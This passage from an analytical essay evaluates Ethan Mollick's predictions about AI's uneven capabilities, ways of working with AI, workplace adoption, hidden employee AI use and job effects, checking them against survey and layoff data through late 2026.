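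Neither has happened so far. METR's results showed that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that takes people just as long, and models struggle with on-screen work that most office workers find easy. The evidence could have contradicted the claim that the frontier would stay uneven, but it has supported the claim up to now. The claim will be harder to test if the remaining gaps really are in taste, because people agree more easily on whether a model has miscounted than on whether a website is dull.

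The writer Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick discusses in *The Shape of AI*, argues that AI's weak spots will stop mattering once AI is better than any human even in those areas. Mollick replied that some gaps might never close, and gave memory as an example, since models don't permanently learn from new tasks. The jump in freelance scores favours Pueyo's view, but Fable 5.2 still failed 59% of projects, so Mollick could still be right. By November 2026 Mollick was wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long the jagged phase would last.

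### Centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers

The 2023 working paper also described two patterns among consultants who used GPT-4 and still got the brand question right. "Centaurs" divided the tasks between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs" passed even parts of a sentence back and forth with it. Mollick recommended both, but the team was still investigating how they affected performance, so the paper doesn't show that either one caused the better answers. The published version leaves the two patterns to a separate study.

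Both patterns assume that a person stays involved throughout, which made sense with chatbots but fits agents less well. In November 2025 Mollick wrote that the human role was moving from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work, and by June 2026 he was testing a model that could work for up to a dozen hours on a detailed specification. *Working with Anthropic's new model feels like being a patron* (Toohey, 2026) describes one of those tests, a map of historical-style travel times. From one ambitious prompt, the model had cheaper models collect 2,200 flights and rail schedules, then wrote and tested the code, leaving little for a person to do under either pattern.

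*Co-Existence* therefore adds the "conjurer", who delegates a substantial task and evaluates the result. The three are ways of working rather than types of people. In *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, Arnold (2026) uses different approaches for different jobs. She reads and first codes her interview data herself, might refine the codes with AI, and leaves AI to turn her weekly circulars into a briefing.

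People also delegated tasks to AI before agents. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises a study of more than 200 BCG consultants that found "self-automators" alongside centaurs and cyborgs. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes self-automators as people who offload a task more fully to AI, and adds that how people use AI affects both the quality of their work and what they learn from it. The conjurer is supposed to differ from the self-automator by judging the result carefully.

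The 2023 consultants had trouble judging GPT-4's answers because the wrong ones came with persuasive arguments. Better models make fewer mistakes, but someone who delegated the Remote Labor Index projects to Fable 5.2 would still need to reject nearly six in ten. Mollick's new category is a good description of how people work with agents, but it is less clear that most people can do the evaluating it depends on.

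## Predictions about adoption and jobs

Whether Mollick's workplace claims come true depends partly on what managers decide, as he often says. This makes several hard to score, because he tends to mix advice to firms with predictions about them.

### Does keeping staff pay?

In *Catastrophe / Eucatastrophe*, published on 14 May 2023, Mollick asked what firms would do if AI made some professional tasks 30% to 80% more productive. He feared that many managers would choose to "fire people, save money". He argued that firms that found uses for their more productive staff "should be able to dominate" firms that produced the same amount "just with less people". He also expected that firms would learn more about AI from their staff if they promised to keep them, and that "scared workers" at other firms would hide their use of it.

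The claim about dominance has no date, and whether it holds depends on demand. A software company whose programmers work twice as fast can probably sell more features, but a payroll department can't run twice as many payrolls. Where demand is limited like this, a firm that cuts staff can undercut one that doesn't.

Some evidence bears on the claim indirectly. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* reports that about one in three teams using AI had high productivity gains, and that none of those gains led to a net cut in headcount. So firms can benefit without cutting jobs, though Gartner, a consultancy, doesn't compare those teams with teams that did cut. Beyond Tweets' *The Human Premium* describes a study in which entry-level headcount grew 12% at the firms that used AI most intensively, faster than their overall headcount. That fits Mollick's argument, but growing firms have more money for AI and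 more reason to hire, so the hiring may have little to do with AI.

A direct test would take firms with similar gains from AI, some of which cut staff and some of which didn't, and compare their sales and profits a few years later. Nobody seems to have published one, so the claim is still open.

### Secret cyborgs

In *Secret Cyborgs*, an earlier 2023 post named for these hidden users, Mollick described a Twitter poll, which he called unscientific, in which more than half of generative AI users said they sometimes used it without telling anyone. He returned to the subject in One Useful Thing on 18 June 2023, the same date as *Wharton professor says employees are hiding A.I. use* (Mollman, 2023). Some employers had banned ChatGPT, he wrote, so people used it on their own phones. Employees also had reason to hide their use because people judge writing differently once they know AI produced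 it, and because revealing how to automate 90% of a job might get colleagues fired. Mollick advised companies to guarantee that AI wouldn't lead to layoffs and to offer prizes as large as a year's salary for the best uses.

Workers were already hiding their AI use, so Mollick gets no credit for forecasting it. There is little evidence of how common it was. *Co-Intelligence* repeated his 2023 admission that "data is hard to come by", as Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence* shows. In May 2025, he wrote in One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work* that official chatbots reached no more than about 20% of workers at most companies, while over 40% of workers admitted using AI. But the 20% seems to come from his conversations with companies and the 40% from a national survey, so the difference doesn't measure how many workers hid their use.

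People can also use their own AI tools openly. North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) describes Gene Walinski, a Home Depot employee who uses an AI assistant on a personal phone about once an hour to answer questions about supplies.

Surveys by the polling firm Gallup give a rough lower limit for unofficial AI use at work. In February 2026, 50% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 41% said their employer had integrated it, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. At least 9% of employees were therefore using AI without an official rollout that they knew of. By August the figures were 53% and 49%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the minimum fell to 4%. The true shares could be much higher, since many people whose employers have integrated AI don't use it. Some of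 the employees using AI without an official rollout will also be doing so openly.

Gallup also found that frequent AI users were twice as likely to fear losing their jobs, though supportive managers could reduce that fear. The link between AI use and fear supports one of the motives Mollick listed. He later added another in *The Economist*, which Hvylya quotes: some people "quietly work 90% less" and would rather not mention it.

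Mollick was partly right, because people do hide their AI use and seem to do so for the reasons he gave. But in May 2025 he also called "shadow AI use" nearly universal. That may be true of companies, if almost every one has a few hidden users, but it can't be true of workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers didn't use AI even once a month.

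### "Signs and Portents"

*Signs and Portents*, published in One Useful Thing on 6 January 2024, promised "hints" about the coming year. Mollick began with Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The table lists his checkable predictions.

| Statement in January 2024 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
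| AI won't have major global effects immediately | No large change in total employment by the end of 2025 | Borne out |
| Models better than GPT-4 will probably come out in 2024 | They did | Borne out |
| AI development will probably speed up before it slows down | It sped up on METR's measure; any slowdown is still to come | Borne out so far |
| Google and Microsoft will build AI into their applications | Both had already started | No credit as a forecast |
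| Most firms will go on ignoring or misreading AI, but more leaders will "wake up" | Adoption grew, but few employees saw their workplace transformed | Partly borne out |
| This failure of imagination will go on hurting companies | No good comparison of fast and slow adopters | Still open |
| The fall in freelance postings will probably "ripple through the economy" | Signs in a few occupations | Partly borne out |
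| No court ruling is likely to do much to stop AI | None had by December 2026 | Still open |
| Convincing fake images will become much more common, especially around elections | He gave no amount | Too vague to score |
| "Almost every area of information security" will change within a year | He didn't say how much change would count | Too vague to score |
| AI in education will make "a lot of progress" in 2024 | He named no measure | Too vague to score |

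The post was better on what AI could already do. Mollick gave the startup HeyGen 30 seconds of video and 30 seconds of speech and got an avatar that could deliver any script in any language. He also made realistic phone pictures of Hello Kitty invading America. He wrote that free models running on a home computer could fake voices and photos, and a reader replied with a recording of an imitation Mollick reading the whole post aloud. This is decent evidence that faking had become easy, but it doesn't support his conclusion that "you really can't trust what you see or hear anymore", which depends on how often people encounter fakes.

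Mollick also wrote that people would need five to ten years to work out what GPT-4 could do, even if AI development stopped. Development continued, so nobody can check this forecast.

His statement about freelancers was based on a study of a large freelancing platform. Postings for jobs that AI could do fell 21% after ChatGPT came out, and postings for graphic design fell 17% after the release of image generators. Goldman Sachs now sees AI hurting employment in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of tech, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). So the effect spread beyond freelancing, but only to certain kinds of work.

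### The hiring rule

One organisation Mollick had spoken to required teams to spend a couple of hours trying to automate a job before advertising it. He presented the rule as an early sign of change, but didn't name the organisation or predict that others would copy it.

Well-known companies did later adopt similar rules. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive told teams in a memo to show why AI couldn't do the work before they asked for more staff, and Duolingo's chief executive set a similar condition the same month. Mollick mentioned both memos in *Making AI Work*, but complained that they didn't describe what working at these companies would be like once AI had changed it. The sign was therefore a good one, but two technology companies are little evidence of how common the rule became elsewhere, or whether teams took it seriously.

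His other example was IgniteTech, a software company whose chief executive gave everyone ChatGPT Plus and some training, paid cash prizes for good prompts, and fired those who hadn't at least tried AI by the end of the month. The firings are in some tension with Mollick's advice to make employees feel safe.

### How many people and firms use AI

Gallup began asking about AI use at work in 2023, when 21% of US employees used it at least occasionally. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* covers mid-2025, and the other Gallup reports cover the rest.

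| Date | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily | Employer has integrated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | – | – | – |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | – |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

At the end of 2025, Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that adoption showed no sign of slowing and would move "increasingly inside organizations". The evidence so far supports this. In about nine months, the share of employees whose employer had integrated AI rose by 11 percentage points, while the share who used it themselves rose by seven.

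But AI use varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used it daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the other industries Gallup tracks.

Figures for firms are lower. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* also reports Census Bureau data that a quarter of all US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

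Executives see even less effect on productivity. Trendflows' *The 50% Milestone No One Is Celebrating* describes an early 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% of whom had noticed no change from AI in three years. CTO Lunch NYC's *Doing Less With More* puts the figure at around 80%, based on a survey of 5,000 firms that may overlap with the first. Yet Mollick said at the end of 2025 that a very high share of top executives reported returns from AI in surveys by his Wharton colleagues. Both findings could be right, because an AI subscription is cheap enough to pay for itself without changing a company's overall productivity.

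### Why people and firms report different things

Part of the difference comes from what the surveys count. Suppose one firm has 500 employees and nine others have ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 85% of employees work for a firm that does. Gallup's broadest measure also counts someone who asks a chatbot for help twice a year as a user, even if their employer doesn't know.

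The time savings are also concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight hours or more a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Only a third of workers used AI at least monthly and saved an hour or more a week. In *Signs and Portents*, Mollick cited improvements of 20% to 80% from experiments. Eight hours is 20% of a 40-hour week, the bottom of that range. The two measures are compatible because the experiments, including the one with consultants, timed or graded particular tasks done with AI, while a working week also includes meetings and tasks that AI doesn't help with.

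Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly reports that the benefits are in individual tasks rather than in wider workplace systems.

In June 2023 Mollick called language models a breakthrough for individual productivity "but not (yet) for organizations". Two years later he argued that firms wouldn't get much from AI until they changed their processes and incentives. This is probably his best prediction about work, and Gallup's 2026 data support it. In organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees said it helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done.

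Gallup's 14% figure is also relevant to Mollick's November 2025 remark that the era of the chatbot was becoming the era of the "digital coworker". Gallup asked about AI in general rather than agents, and only six months after the remark. But ordinary workplaces hadn't yet changed much, so it remains unclear whether his remark applies to them.

Mollick's ideas about writing suggest another reason why time savings may not reach profits. In February 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, he said organisations treat a document's length and polish as evidence of effort, and that AI can now produce both without it. If a report mainly served to show that somebody had worked hard, writing it in five minutes won't raise the company's profits. Mollick (2024) predicted in *Co-Intelligence* that the change AI brings to the meaning of work would have "a large effect", as when spreadsheets moved clerks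 on to bigger questions, but this prediction is too vague to score.

### Jobs

Mollick has been cautious about predicting job losses. In 2023, on McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on the brave new world of generative AI*, he described a public remark by the chief executive of Turnitin, the plagiarism-detection company. The executive thought Turnitin could get rid of 70% or 80% of its engineers and marketers within 18 months. "I don't know if I'd go that far," Mollick said. In June 2024 he told Stanford Seed that discussing job losses wasn't very useful because nobody knew what would happen. He argued that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that AI would take over some tasks and leave people with the rest.

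By May 2025 Mollick could point to evidence that AI had had no major effect on wages or hours worked by the end of 2024. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that AI was "probably not responsible for large-scale labor market changes yet", but he mentioned a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford which suggested that fields such as software were hiring fewer junior people and more senior ones.

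Layoff figures fit Mollick's view. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is around 0.13% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the trend would predict, although laid-off marketers are unlikely to get those jobs.

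The layoff count relies on companies' stated reasons for cutting jobs, which can depend on the audience. According to CTO Lunch NYC, Mark Zuckerberg credited AI with productivity gains on a call with investors, then told Meta's employees that AI efficiency wasn't driving the layoffs. Other companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

A layoff count also excludes jobs that teams automate instead of advertising, as the hiring rule encourages. AI could therefore be reducing opportunities for young workers, as the Stanford paper suggests, without adding much to the 208,000. The growth in entry-level jobs at heavy AI users doesn't rule this out, since those firms may be expanding while others hire fewer beginners. Mollick's statement about the end of 2025 holds for employment as a whole, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect on jobs.

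### Mollick's position in November 2026

By November 2026 Mollick was sure that AI would affect jobs and wanted governments to encourage "augmentation rather than automation", meaning AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He told Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that jobs "tend to evolve" and that firing everyone and replacing them with AI doesn't build a competitive advantage, which is close to what he wrote in May 2023. He also said that it's "not like everything is happening immediately". That is hard to reconcile with the near future he described to WBUR in July 2025, in which "everything will change all at once".

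Others expected much faster displacement. The Turnitin executive's 18-month deadline passed around the end of 2024 without a change on that scale in employment in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so that forecast is still open. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years. Economists in a survey that Mollick cited in *Signs and Portents* predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

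Mollick's position lies between these, and the evidence up to late 2026 fits it fairly well. But he has never said how many jobs he expects AI to eliminate or by when, so a wide range of outcomes would fit it too.

Like Mollick, MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* argues that AI can make workers more capable, but only if leaders design and deploy it to augment human judgment. This policy is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the same tool can augment one person and replace another. If AI lets a senior programmer work without a junior colleague, the senior programmer becomes more productive and the junior one doesn't get hired.
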